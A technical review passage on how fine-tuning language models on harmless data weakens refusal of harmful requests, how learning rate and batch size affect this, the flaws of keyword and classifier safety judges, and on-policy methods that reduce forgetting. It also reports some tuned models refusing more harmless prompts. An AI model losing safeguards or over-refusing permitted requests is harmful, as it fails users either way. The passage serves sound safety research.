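Results on the chemistry task suggest that careful selection of settings with the ordinary loss may protect about as much as FINCH's schedule does. In the FINCH experiments, SFT on Qwen3-4B gained 33.3 points and lost 10.9, while FINCH gained 35.8 and lost 1.6. Joshi and colleagues used chemistry data from the same source with Qwen2.5-7B, and their joint rule found SFT settings that gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. The models and benchmarks differ, so these results don't show which approach is better. There is no such result for the invented-authors task, where FINCH's advantage over the low-rate runs was largest.

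## Safety behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which later studies usually take as their starting point. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on general instruction-and-answer datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Both models gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning, though the increase was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

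For example, a developer might fine-tune a chatbot to teach high-school students and trust the starting model's safeguards without checking them again. Nobody would then notice that the training had weakened them.

The researchers did not search for good settings. For Llama 2, they followed an official fine-tuning recipe, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI let them choose only the number of epochs. Their result may therefore not hold under other settings.

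### Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training, just as it may forget how to program, or training it to be helpful may work against its training to be harmless. The second could happen with a dataset such as Dolly, where an answer normally follows every instruction. Training on it makes the model more likely to answer, and since the data contain no dangerous requests, no example teaches the model to refuse them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filtering the data for harmful content doesn't help much, because harmless examples pass the filter.

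Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the damage to safety comes from the content of the answers or from the process of fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, once with the published answers and once with answers the model had written. The model's own answers did much less damage. With the Dolly questions, they made the model safer after one epoch, though by the end of training it was slightly less safe than before fine-tuning. This fits Diao and colleagues' observation that a model's own answers contain few tokens that conflict with its confident predictions. But those answers also keep the model's usual tone and caution, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new information from that of a new style.

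Safety training may also be easier to lose than other training. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B on two tasks in succession, one for safety and one for science or common sense, in both orders. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on social stereotypes, and replying well to someone who objects to an offensive remark. In all nine pairings, the model lost more performance on the first task when that task was the safety one. For example, training on school science after the stereotype questions cut accuracy on those questions from 98.0% to 54.6%, while the reverse order lowered the science score by only one point.

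They explain the difference by the curvature of the loss. Let $L_A$ be the loss on the first task, $\theta_A$ the weights after learning it, and $\Delta$ the change in the weights during the second task. If the first round of training ended near a minimum, then

$$L_A(\theta_A+\Delta) - L_A(\theta_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

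where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_A$ and $\rho(H)$ is the sharpness. The damage can therefore grow with the sharpness of the old task's loss and with the square of the distance that the new task moves the weights. Two of the three safety tasks had markedly sharper minima than the others, and a higher learning rate in the second round caused more forgetting. None of these tasks is the refusal of harmful requests, however. The researchers deliberately used a model without safety training, because refusals would have interfered with their measurements.

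### Changing the settings on the same data

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of the reported harm. They started from Qi and colleagues' settings, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and eight examples per GPU on two GPUs. Most of their experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they also tested Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Microsoft's three-billion-weight Phi-3.

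The researchers fine-tuned on three sets of instructions and answers: Dolly (about 14,400 examples), Alpaca (about 49,800) and samples from ORCA. They varied the learning rate, number of epochs, batch size and gradient accumulation. They gave the slower settings more epochs so that a low rate of harmful responses would not just reflect less learning.

The researchers used MT-Bench as the target score, with GPT-4o rating answers to varied instructions from 1 to 10. To measure safety, they used 520 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful if it contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases. GPT-4o also rated these responses from 1 (safest) to 5. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, including results for a weight-averaging method the researchers propose.

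| Training data | Method | MT-Bench | Harmful responses by keyword (%) | Mean harmfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Starting recipe | 4.46 | 15.96 | 1.594 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.89 | 4.62 | 1.338 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70 | 1.024 |
| Alpaca | Starting recipe | 4.98 | 18.46 | 1.634 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 4.67 | 8.08 | 1.340 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.08 | 1.052 |

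On Dolly, tuning cut harmful responses from 83 to 24 out of 520, and the target score rose slightly. A developer choosing between the two models by target score alone would have chosen the safer one. On Alpaca, tuning cut harmful responses from 96 to 42, but the target score fell by 0.31, so the same developer would have chosen the less safe model.

Neither difference in target score means much. For the starting recipe on Dolly, the paper reports an MT-Bench score of 4.46 in one table and 3.88 in another, with 15.96% harmful responses in both. If the same model was scored twice, its two scores differ by more than the scores of different settings do, so the target score can't distinguish settings whose rates of harmful responses differ two- or threefold.

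The effect of training length depended on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00005, harmful responses stayed common regardless of the number of epochs. At 0.00002, they fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, with a similar target-task score.

The choice of data mattered even more than the settings. After training on 15,000 ORCA examples, the model gave no harmful responses by the keyword count, and after 50,000 it gave one. Its MT-Bench scores of 4.83 and 5.04 were comparable to those of the other models. To explain the result, Kim and colleagues measured how similar each dataset was to a set of safety examples. ORCA was the most similar, but it scored only 0.013, where 1 would mean identical structure, so they doubt that similarity alone is the explanation.

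The tuned settings look less favourable on other tests. On WildJailbreak prompts, the tuned Dolly model still gave harmful responses 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% under the starting recipe. Its score on harmless prompts from the same collection fell from 80.5% to 74.8%. Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 became much safer with tuning, but lost 8.6 and 5.2 points on the harmless prompts. Some of the safety improvement may therefore come from models refusing more prompts of every kind, which MT-Bench did not detect. The paper's tables also omit the starting models, so readers can compare the fine-tuned models with each other but can't tell how much safety each one lost.

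### How far the weights can move

Kim and colleagues explain why settings matter by proposing a safety basin, a region around the starting weights in which the model keeps its safeguards. Large updates can move the model out of this region while it still performs well on ordinary tasks. To test this, they added random noise to the starting model's weights. With a moderate amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.004), the model lost its safeguards, while its MT-Bench score declined only slowly. The noise contained no training examples, so a dataset's content can't be the whole cause of lost safeguards.

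They also found that models whose weights had moved further tended to give more harmful responses. But this distance is only a rough guide, as Joshi and colleagues tracked it in their runs and saw no clear difference between those that ended in catastrophic forgetting and those that didn't.

The weight-averaging method follows from the same idea. Alongside the weights $\theta_t$ after update $t$, the training program keeps a running average:

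$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the earlier average (above, it stood for the learning rate). With $\eta=0.25$, harmful responses on Dolly fell to 2.70%. With $\eta=0.4$ there were none, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29. The averaging had to be done at every update, since doing it only at every fifth raised the rate of harmful responses to 12.12%. The method needs no safety examples. An alternative that used such examples to block conflicting updates lowered the rate to 0.58%, but its MT-Bench score was 3.81.

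The formula doesn't explain these results very well. After $t$ updates, the starting weights make up $\eta^t$ of the average. For $\eta=0.25$, that is about one millionth after ten updates, and an epoch on Dolly has about 900 updates. The average should therefore stay very close to the current weights and preserve almost nothing of the starting model. The program the researchers ran may differ from the formula, and the paper also gives two values of $\eta$ for its main experiments, 0.1 and 0.25. The results are still evidence that a model can learn from Dolly and stay safe, but developers should test the method before using it.

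### What keyword matching misses

Keyword matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it detects phrases rather than harm. Kim and colleagues count a response as safe if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "I cannot", "unethical", "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!", so a response that calls an act illegal and then explains how to do it would pass.

The method can also count a safe reply as harmful. One of the paper's examples of good behaviour is a reply to a request for a guide to spreading fake news. The model answers "You can't create and distribute fake news" and describes the damage that false reports do. The method would count this reply as harmful because the printed text contains none of the listed phrases.

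Keyword matching is particularly unreliable after fine-tuning, because training changes how a model phrases things. A model that has learned the style of Dolly may refuse without a stock apology, while another may apologise and then comply. GPT-4o's ratings support the main finding on Dolly but suggest a smaller effect. Harmful responses fell by 71% according to keyword matching, but the mean rating fell from 1.594 to 1.338, only 43% of the way to a perfect score of 1. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the rating also counts partly harmful answers, but a developer shouldn't assume that tuning removed almost three quarters of the harm.

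### Safety losses that joint selection accepted

The joint rule of Joshi and colleagues selected a bar-exam run that was much less safe than the starting model. Its refusal score fell from 77.22% to 65.22% on WildGuardTest and roughly halved on WildJailbreak, from an already low 21.54% to 10.68%.

Safety makes up only two of the nine categories in the average, so the two declines account for 2.5 of the 9.9 points of forgetting. On Science and ToolUse, where the same rule led to gentler settings, the chosen runs lost only 2.1 and 3.5 points on WildGuardTest.

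The average is even more misleading for the larger model. After bar-exam training, Qwen2.5-14B lost 5.3 points of prior capability on average, which looks moderate, but its WildJailbreak score fell from 32.81% to 15.16%. A seven-point rise in programming partly offset that loss in the average. A developer who cares about safety would have to check the safety score separately or set a limit for it.

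WildGuard, an automated judge, assessed the responses, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the labels in each dataset. The declines are large enough to take seriously, but the published scores don't measure how severe the additional harmful answers were.

### Choosing settings by a real goal

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by target-task accuracy, and they did so in their own experiments. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, tested every checkpoint on 1,840 harmful prompts, and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to label harmful responses. The table gives the percentage of responses labelled harmful for the starting models and for the most accurate checkpoint on each task.

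| Model | Starting model | GSM8K (mathematics) | Science10k (reasoned answers) | BoolQ (true or false) | ARC (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.39 | 11.23 | 10.76 | 17.14 | 10.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.11 | 6.93 | 3.62 | 7.78 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.01 | 8.46 | 14.15 | 5.18 | 48.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.80 | 7.03 | 5.71 | 7.10 | 35.76 |

On the two tasks with written-out answers, GSM8K and Science10k, the share of harmful responses rose in four cases and fell in four. Qwen3-4B, the least safe model at the start, became much safer. The harmful share generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept rising, so the most accurate checkpoint was often safer than earlier ones. A developer who stopped early as a precaution could have ended up with a model that was both less accurate and less safe. The researchers don't know why the harmful share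 falls after the initial rise.

Other studies disagree about the effect of longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that harm rose or stayed at its higher level through all five epochs. But they used a LoRA learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of the other study's, and about 1,140 updates in total, compared with nearly 4,000 in the Alpaca runs of Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Fraser and colleagues may have stopped before any recovery could begin, as Ren and colleagues nearly did with instruction following at a low learning rate. Nobody has tested this explanation for safety.

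Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed at 0.0002, so their results don't show that choosing a learning rate by accuracy is safe. Accuracy could also be a poor guide to safety among the settings they did vary. They compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the changes made in fine-tuning to fit the difference between a model's versions before and after safety training. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reached 68.46% with LoRA and 67.78% with SafeLoRA, a difference of nine questions out of 1,319. Selecting by accuracy would keep the LoRA model, although Llama Guard classified about 128 of its responses as harmful, compared with 59 of the SafeLoRA model's.

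Selecting by safety alone can also give poor results. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gave 2.50% harmful responses instead of 3.18%, but its accuracy was only 49.73%. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful responses (6.72% against 3.62%).

### When the answer is a single letter

The jump to 48.74% for Qwen3-4B after ARC training comes largely from the single-letter replies that models give after training on multiple-choice questions, rather than from a loss of safeguards. These replies don't help anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard classified many of them as unsafe, probably because its training included nothing like them. Keyword matching would make the same mistake, since a single letter contains no refusal phrase.

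The model may still have lost the ability to explain why it won't help. It may also have lost its safeguards without the test revealing it, because a one-letter reply is too short to comply with a request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend identifying incoherent replies by measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability. They also suggest putting the safety questions in the format of the target task, which would be closer to how people will use the model.

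Judges can disagree about coherent answers as well. The researchers compared Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, with a classifier from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, which checks whether the model did what the user asked. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because a model can answer a dangerous question with safe advice. For Llama-3.2-1B, harm fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose, so the choice of checkpoint would depend on the judge. Safety results also depend on the prompts. After GSM8K training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its starting version on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of unambiguously harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

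This may help explain why *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found only a rise from 5.11% to 6.93% with the same model and dataset. However, the two studies may have used different evaluations and training settings.

### Repeated runs and other languages

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score varies across random seeds and across repeated tests of the same model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on part of Alpaca, with five seeds each, and tested them on the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. Even a single unchanged model gave different scores on repeated tests, and in one case it rebuked the user in one run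 and complied with the same request in another.

That result was measured at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model vary its answers. At zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, the Llama models were somewhat safer on average. A developer who tests at zero and releases the model at 0.7 may therefore underestimate the risk.

Compliance rose for both models on both datasets under every seed, so the noise doesn't overturn the main result. However, the paper calls the models instruction-tuned but links to their plain pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, part of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind. Compliance fell for GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI checks such models before customers can use them and may add protections, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning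 itself. Some of the answers the model did give were more toxic than the starting model's, which a count of refusals would have missed.

All of these tests were in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) translated harmless data into nine languages, fine-tuned Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on the translations for one epoch, and ran SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, while other models shifted towards refusing too much. General capability scores did not reflect these changes.

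Training in other languages often changed the models' internal representations less than training in English did, but it could still change their safety behaviour considerably, so a small change in representations does not guarantee safety. Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied with harmful requests less in the local language than in English, perhaps because they were less competent in it. Some of the increase in compliance after fine-tuning may reflect better command of the language, though this would not make the answers less harmful to the people who receive them.

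### Before a safety score can guide the choice

A developer who uses a safety score to choose fine-tuning settings needs to test the starting model with the same prompts, temperature and judge as every candidate. Without that comparison, a low rate of harmful responses could mean either that fine-tuning did little damage or that the starting model was unusually safe.

The test also has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. Suppose one setting produces 5% harmful responses and another 7%. With 440 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the safer setting could easily look worse. With 1,840 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, which is usually small enough to rank the two correctly. More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs, so each leading candidate also needs several seeds.

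A test that uses only harmful prompts would give a good safety score to a model that refuses everything or can no longer write coherently. The test therefore also needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a check that the replies make sense. Someone should also read a sample of the fine-tuned models' replies and compare their verdicts with the judge's, because a judge that is reliable on the starting model may misjudge replies written in a different style.

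The prompts should cover the languages people will use with the model, and the results should include separate scores for different kinds of harm. Ung and colleagues found that after one round of common-sense training, their model's ability to recognise toxic statements about Muslims fell ten points more than its average.

Finally, the developer should use separate prompts for choosing settings and for reporting results, just as with the target task.

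## Batch size and the number of updates

Studies disagree more about batch size than about any other setting. Joshi and colleagues found that at low learning rates, models trained with small batches retained their prior capabilities as well as models trained with large ones. Two safety studies, one by Qi and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues, link small batches to more harmful responses.

The results are hard to compare because changing the batch size changes two things at once. With $n$ training examples, $E$ epochs and a batch size of $B$, the number of updates is

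$$U = \frac{E\,n}{B}$$

so going from 64 examples per batch to 16 gives four times as many updates. Each update also becomes noisier, since a gradient averaged over 16 examples has about twice the random error of one averaged over 64. What the extra updates and the extra noise do to the model depends on how far each update moves the weights, and therefore on the learning rate.

### Gradient accumulation

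A GPU often can't process 64 long examples at once. With gradient accumulation, the training program processes a few examples at a time, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights only after all 64. If it averages the loss correctly, this update is the same as one from processing all 64 together. Joshi and colleagues processed one example at a time and accumulated gradients to reach batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64.

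Gradient accumulation is another way to enlarge the batch, although Kim and colleagues list it as a separate setting. The batch size to compare across studies is the number of examples per GPU multiplied by the number of GPUs and the number of accumulation steps. With eight examples on each of two GPUs and 20 accumulation steps, each update uses 320 examples.

### Counting the updates in the ToolUse pair

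The ToolUse training set has 4,046 examples, so two epochs take about 506 updates at a batch size of 16 and about 126 at 64. The table shows the same calculation for the two runs with similar target scores, one of which lost 1.43 points of prior capability and the other 10.71.

| | Run that retained more | Run that forgot more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| Updates | 506 | 126 | 0.25 |
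| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 5 |
| Peak rate × updates | 0.0051 | 0.0063 | 1.25 |
| Peak rate × square root of updates | 0.00022 | 0.00056 | 2.5 |
| Peak rate squared × updates | $5.1\times10^{-8}$ | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | 6.25 |

The peak learning rate times the number of updates is roughly the furthest a weight could move if every update pushed it in the same direction. This distance differs by only a quarter between the two runs, although one forgot about seven times as much as the other. If the updates pushed in random directions, the typical distance would grow with the square root of the number of updates, and the runs would differ by a factor of 2.5. Their largest single steps differ fivefold.

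These figures are simplifications. Joshi and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first tenth of training and then lowered it along a cosine curve, so the average was about half the peak. This halves both totals but leaves their ratio unchanged. AdamW also adjusts each step based on recent gradients, so a weight can move by much less than the learning rate.

The last row of the table uses the square of the learning rate, which appears in the bound that Prashant and colleagues derived for FINCH. The sums of the squared rates over each run differ by a factor of 6.25. This is close to the measured difference in forgetting, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the bound is only an upper limit.

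### What the total learning rate predicts

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models with six million weights on English text and fine-tuned them on Spanish, stopping each run when it reached the same loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting but needed more updates. Among the lowest rates, the learning rate times the number of updates was constant, and lowering the rate further did not reduce forgetting any more. In that range, this product indicates how much the model will learn. At higher rates, a model can learn the same amount and forget more, as happened in the ToolUse pair.

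*Octen-WebGR* (2026) studied a model that answers a search query by generating the identifier of a web page. Later training gradually erased what the model had learned from earlier query-page pairs, and the amount lost depended on the learning rate summed over the later updates, regardless of batch size. For the ToolUse pair, this rule would predict about 25% more forgetting in the damaged model, far less than Joshi and colleagues measured. The rule may hold only for moderate steps, or only for memorised query-page pairs and not for broad skills such as following instructions. The *Octen-WebGR* study also used only one run per configuration.

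### Changing the learning rate along with the batch size

For plain gradient descent, the usual advice is to change the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, needs a smaller adjustment. According to *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), a study of reinforcement learning, developers should divide Adam's learning rate by $\sqrt{c}$ when they divide the batch size by $c$. The rule holds until the batch approaches a critical size, beyond which increasing it helps less.

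The difference arises because Adam divides the average recent gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. More of the noise cancels out in a larger batch, which makes the squared gradients smaller and the steps longer. *Batch size invariant Adam* (2024) points out that Adam's effective learning rate therefore depends on the batch size even if the developer keeps the nominal rate fixed.

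The square-root rule converts a rate of 0.00005 at batch size 64 to 0.000025 at batch size 16. The ToolUse run that retained more used 0.00001, less than half that rate, so its training was gentler than the rule would call for at the smaller batch size. A developer who wanted to repeat that run at batch size 64 would choose 0.00002 by the square-root rule or 0.00004 by the proportional rule, and the second is close to the 0.00005 that did the damage. *Octen-WebGR* recommends proportional scaling for its own training. Both rules are meant to keep learning similar, but neither guarantees retention, so the developer would still have to test prior capabilities again.

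### Small batches at low learning rates

The full sweep is better evidence about batch size than the ToolUse pair, because Joshi and colleagues trained with all three batch sizes at every learning rate. Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger batches on the target task, and retention was no worse. They suggest the additional updates explain the better target scores. Above that rate, the effect of batch size varied between tasks and methods. The SFT runs they selected by gain minus forgetting used a batch size of 16 for all three tasks on both the 7B and the 14B model.

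At a given learning rate, a batch size of 16 has four times the total of a batch size of 64, so the rule from *Octen-WebGR* would predict more forgetting. Joshi and colleagues saw no extra forgetting, though a fourfold difference would be hard to detect if the larger loss were only about a point. In this range, choosing the batch size by target score alone seems harmless, because the score tends to favour small batches and they retain just as much. The developer still has to know that the learning rate is low enough, and can't tell that from the target score.

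Joshi and colleagues also tested whether adding a third epoch at a low learning rate could replace using a higher rate. On Science, the extra epoch slightly improved the target score and hardly changed retention, but the model still scored below the best results from two epochs at higher rates.

However, the third epoch was a fairly small change. At a batch size of 16, it increases the number of updates by half, from 334 to about 501, whereas raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 triples the rate. If the relationship that Marek and colleagues found holds here, the lower rate would need six epochs to learn as much as the higher one does in two. Training for six epochs might not work, because the model could memorise the answers to the 2,674 questions, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

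### Small batches and harmful responses

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for one epoch with the recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. After training on Alpaca, the share of the model's responses to harmful requests that received the most harmful rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They then tried a learning rate of 0.00005 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses, which they suggest may be because the updates were larger and less stable.

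Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256, and separately with 1, 5, 10 and 20 gradient accumulation steps. For Llama-3.2-1B, they compared batch sizes of 16 and 32 and the same four accumulation settings. They associate small batches with lost safeguards, and report that more accumulation steps reduced harmful responses while MT-Bench scores stayed similar.

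The table gives the number of updates in one epoch, assuming 14,400 examples for Dolly, 49,800 for Alpaca and 16 examples per accumulation step.

| Comparison | Examples per update | Updates per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca, recommended settings | 128 | 389 |
| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca, smaller batches | 64, 32, 16 | 778, 1,556, 3,113 |
| Kim and colleagues, Dolly, batch size | 256, 64, 16 | 56, 225, 900 |
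| Kim and colleagues, Dolly, accumulation | 320, 160, 80, 16 | 45, 90, 180, 900 |

Kim and colleagues used a default batch size of 16, an eighth of the recommended size, so their starting recipe was more aggressive than the official one. Some of their improvement from tuning may come from undoing this difference.

### Why the studies disagree

The learning rate probably explains part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues used 0.00002 by default, and if they kept it there when they changed the batch size, their small-batch runs also had a higher effective learning rate. By the square-root rule, going from 256 examples to 16 without lowering the rate is like quadrupling the rate at the original batch size. Joshi and colleagues found that small batches were reliably harmless only at low rates, which supports this explanation. For Llama 2, a rate of 0.00005 seems too high, because harmful responses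 stayed common however long Kim and colleagues trained at that rate. It is less clear whether 0.00002 is also too high.

The number of updates is a weaker explanation. More epochs mean more updates, but longer training at a learning rate of 0.00002 made Kim and colleagues' model safer, and Qi and colleagues found that more epochs didn't necessarily increase harm. Updates could still matter early in training, when Vishnubhotla and colleagues usually saw harm rise. With a batch size of 256, one epoch on Dolly takes only 56 updates, so a one-epoch run may end before most of that rise.

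Gradient noise could also do damage. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), a small network trained on a simple curve forgot less as batch size increased, up to about a quarter of the training set. One comparison by Kim and colleagues may also support this. For Llama-3.2-1B, they seem to have matched 1, 5, 10 and 20 accumulation steps with 1, 5, 10 and 20 epochs, which would keep the number of updates about equal. If so, fewer updates can't explain the lower rate of harmful responses with more accumulation. But the model with the most accumulation also went through the data 20 times, and in their other experiment longer training alone reduced harm.

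The studies also measure different things. Joshi and colleagues base their conclusion about batch size on an average across nine categories. If one safety score changed by 11.3 points, as much as tuning achieved for Kim and colleagues on Dolly, that average would move by only 1.3 points. Small batches could therefore weaken refusal noticeably without changing the average much. The safety results, by contrast, are highly sensitive to the choice of judge and prompts.

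The learning rate has the most direct support of these explanations, but that evidence doesn't rule out the others. Training with a small batch at a low learning rate could leave most abilities intact and still weaken refusals.

### An experiment that would decide

Joshi and colleagues could answer part of the question without more training, because they tested every run in their sweep on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak. They could compare the safety scores of the three batch sizes at each learning rate. If smaller batches reduced refusals at low learning rates while the overall average held steady, the difference in measures would explain much of the conflict.

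To separate the other causes, researchers would need to train one safety-tuned model on harmless data with batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256, at learning rates from clearly gentle to clearly destructive. They would then need to compare the runs after equal numbers of epochs and again after equal numbers of updates. Alpaca has enough examples to make the second comparison without repeating any. One pass takes about 194 updates at a batch size of 256, and the same number of updates at a batch size of 16 uses about 3,100 examples. The runs would still use different amounts of data, which is unavoidable when batch sizes differ and the number of updates is fixed.

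If small batches increase harm only at high learning rates, the rate is responsible. If the difference between batch sizes disappears when the number of updates is equal, the additional updates caused it. If the difference remains at low rates with equal updates, noisy gradients are the more likely cause, though the smaller amount of data could also contribute. Training with a batch size of 256 on the same 3,100 examples, repeated until the number of updates matches, would test whether the amount of data matters. Each combination would need several seeds and a test that includes harmless prompts.

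## Comparing fine-tuning methods when settings are not tuned for retention

When researchers compare training methods, the settings they choose for each one can determine which appears to forget less. In their ToolUse experiments, Joshi and colleagues also trained a model with the on-policy method that Shenfeld and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to SFT. It scored 67.35% on the target task and averaged 64.39% on the six earlier benchmarks. That average was ten points higher than that of the SFT run with the higher learning rate, which had the same target score, but less than one point higher than that of the SFT run with the lower learning rate.

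Several research groups argue that SFT causes forgetting because the model is trained on answers it did not generate, and that on-policy training largely avoids the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) already repeats the claim. Joshi and colleagues reply that much of the reported difference in forgetting comes from the settings chosen for SFT.

### Learning from rewards

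Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each reward with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

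Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If two of five answers are correct, each correct one has an $A_i$ of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO therefore needs a way to score answers and a model that sometimes succeeds, but no example answers.

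In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this process keeps a model close to where it started. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are correct. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives 0.625 and 0.375. The researchers prove that this distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any that is always correct. Here the divergence is 0.22. If the training examples always use the second answer, SFT pushes that answer's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 1.20, even though both models would answer perfectly.

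### The evidence for on-policy training

*RL's Razor* compares GRPO with SFT by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. As the target score rose, scores on earlier benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply when the model was trained on mathematics. On chemistry, an on-policy method that learns only from correct answers retained about as much as GRPO, while an offline method that learns from both correct and incorrect answers behaved like SFT, so learning from incorrect answers could not explain GRPO's better retention.

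The same paper suggests that off-policy training need not cause much forgetting. In a small image-classification test, the researchers calculated the correct labels that would change the model's predictions least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting may therefore depend on how close the training answers are to what the model already predicts, whether or not the model generated them.

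*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with SFT on correct answers from a much larger Llama model. After training on MMLU questions, Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points with SFT and lost 38.5 on other tasks. With GRPO it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it gained 25.5 points with SFT and lost 36.4 on other tasks, while with GRPO it gained 60.4, again without a loss. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

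Chen and colleagues also tested how recently the model must have generated the answers it trains on. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch, SFT reached similar target scores with little or no forgetting. This is good evidence that on-policy data can help, and generating answers once per epoch would save developers from doing so at every update.

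Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a similar difference in a model that reads images and text. After SFT on seven tasks in sequence, its accuracy on the first task, ScienceQA, had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%. Its score on MMMU, a general test, fell from 52.1% to 40.1% with SFT but rose to 54.2% with reinforcement learning.

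### Self-distillation

Many datasets contain example answers but no way to score new ones. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, makes on-policy training possible with such data by using one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees the example answer. The student writes an answer $\hat y$, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards those of the teacher:

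$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\Vert\, p_t), \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t}), \qquad q_t = \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<t})$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $t$, $x$ is the question, $y^*$ is the example answer, and $\theta$ are the student's weights. The teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the student's. After each update, they move a small fraction $\alpha$ (such as 1%) of the way towards the student's current weights, so the teacher improves without copying every fluctuation.

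The teacher can be useful because an example makes the task much easier. On ToolUse, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when given an example. After SDFT, the student scored 70.6% without examples and averaged 65.4% on earlier benchmarks, compared with 63.2% and 56.0% after SFT. On medical questions, it scored 40.2% after SDFT and 35.5% after SFT, with averages of 65.4% and 60.2% on the earlier benchmarks.

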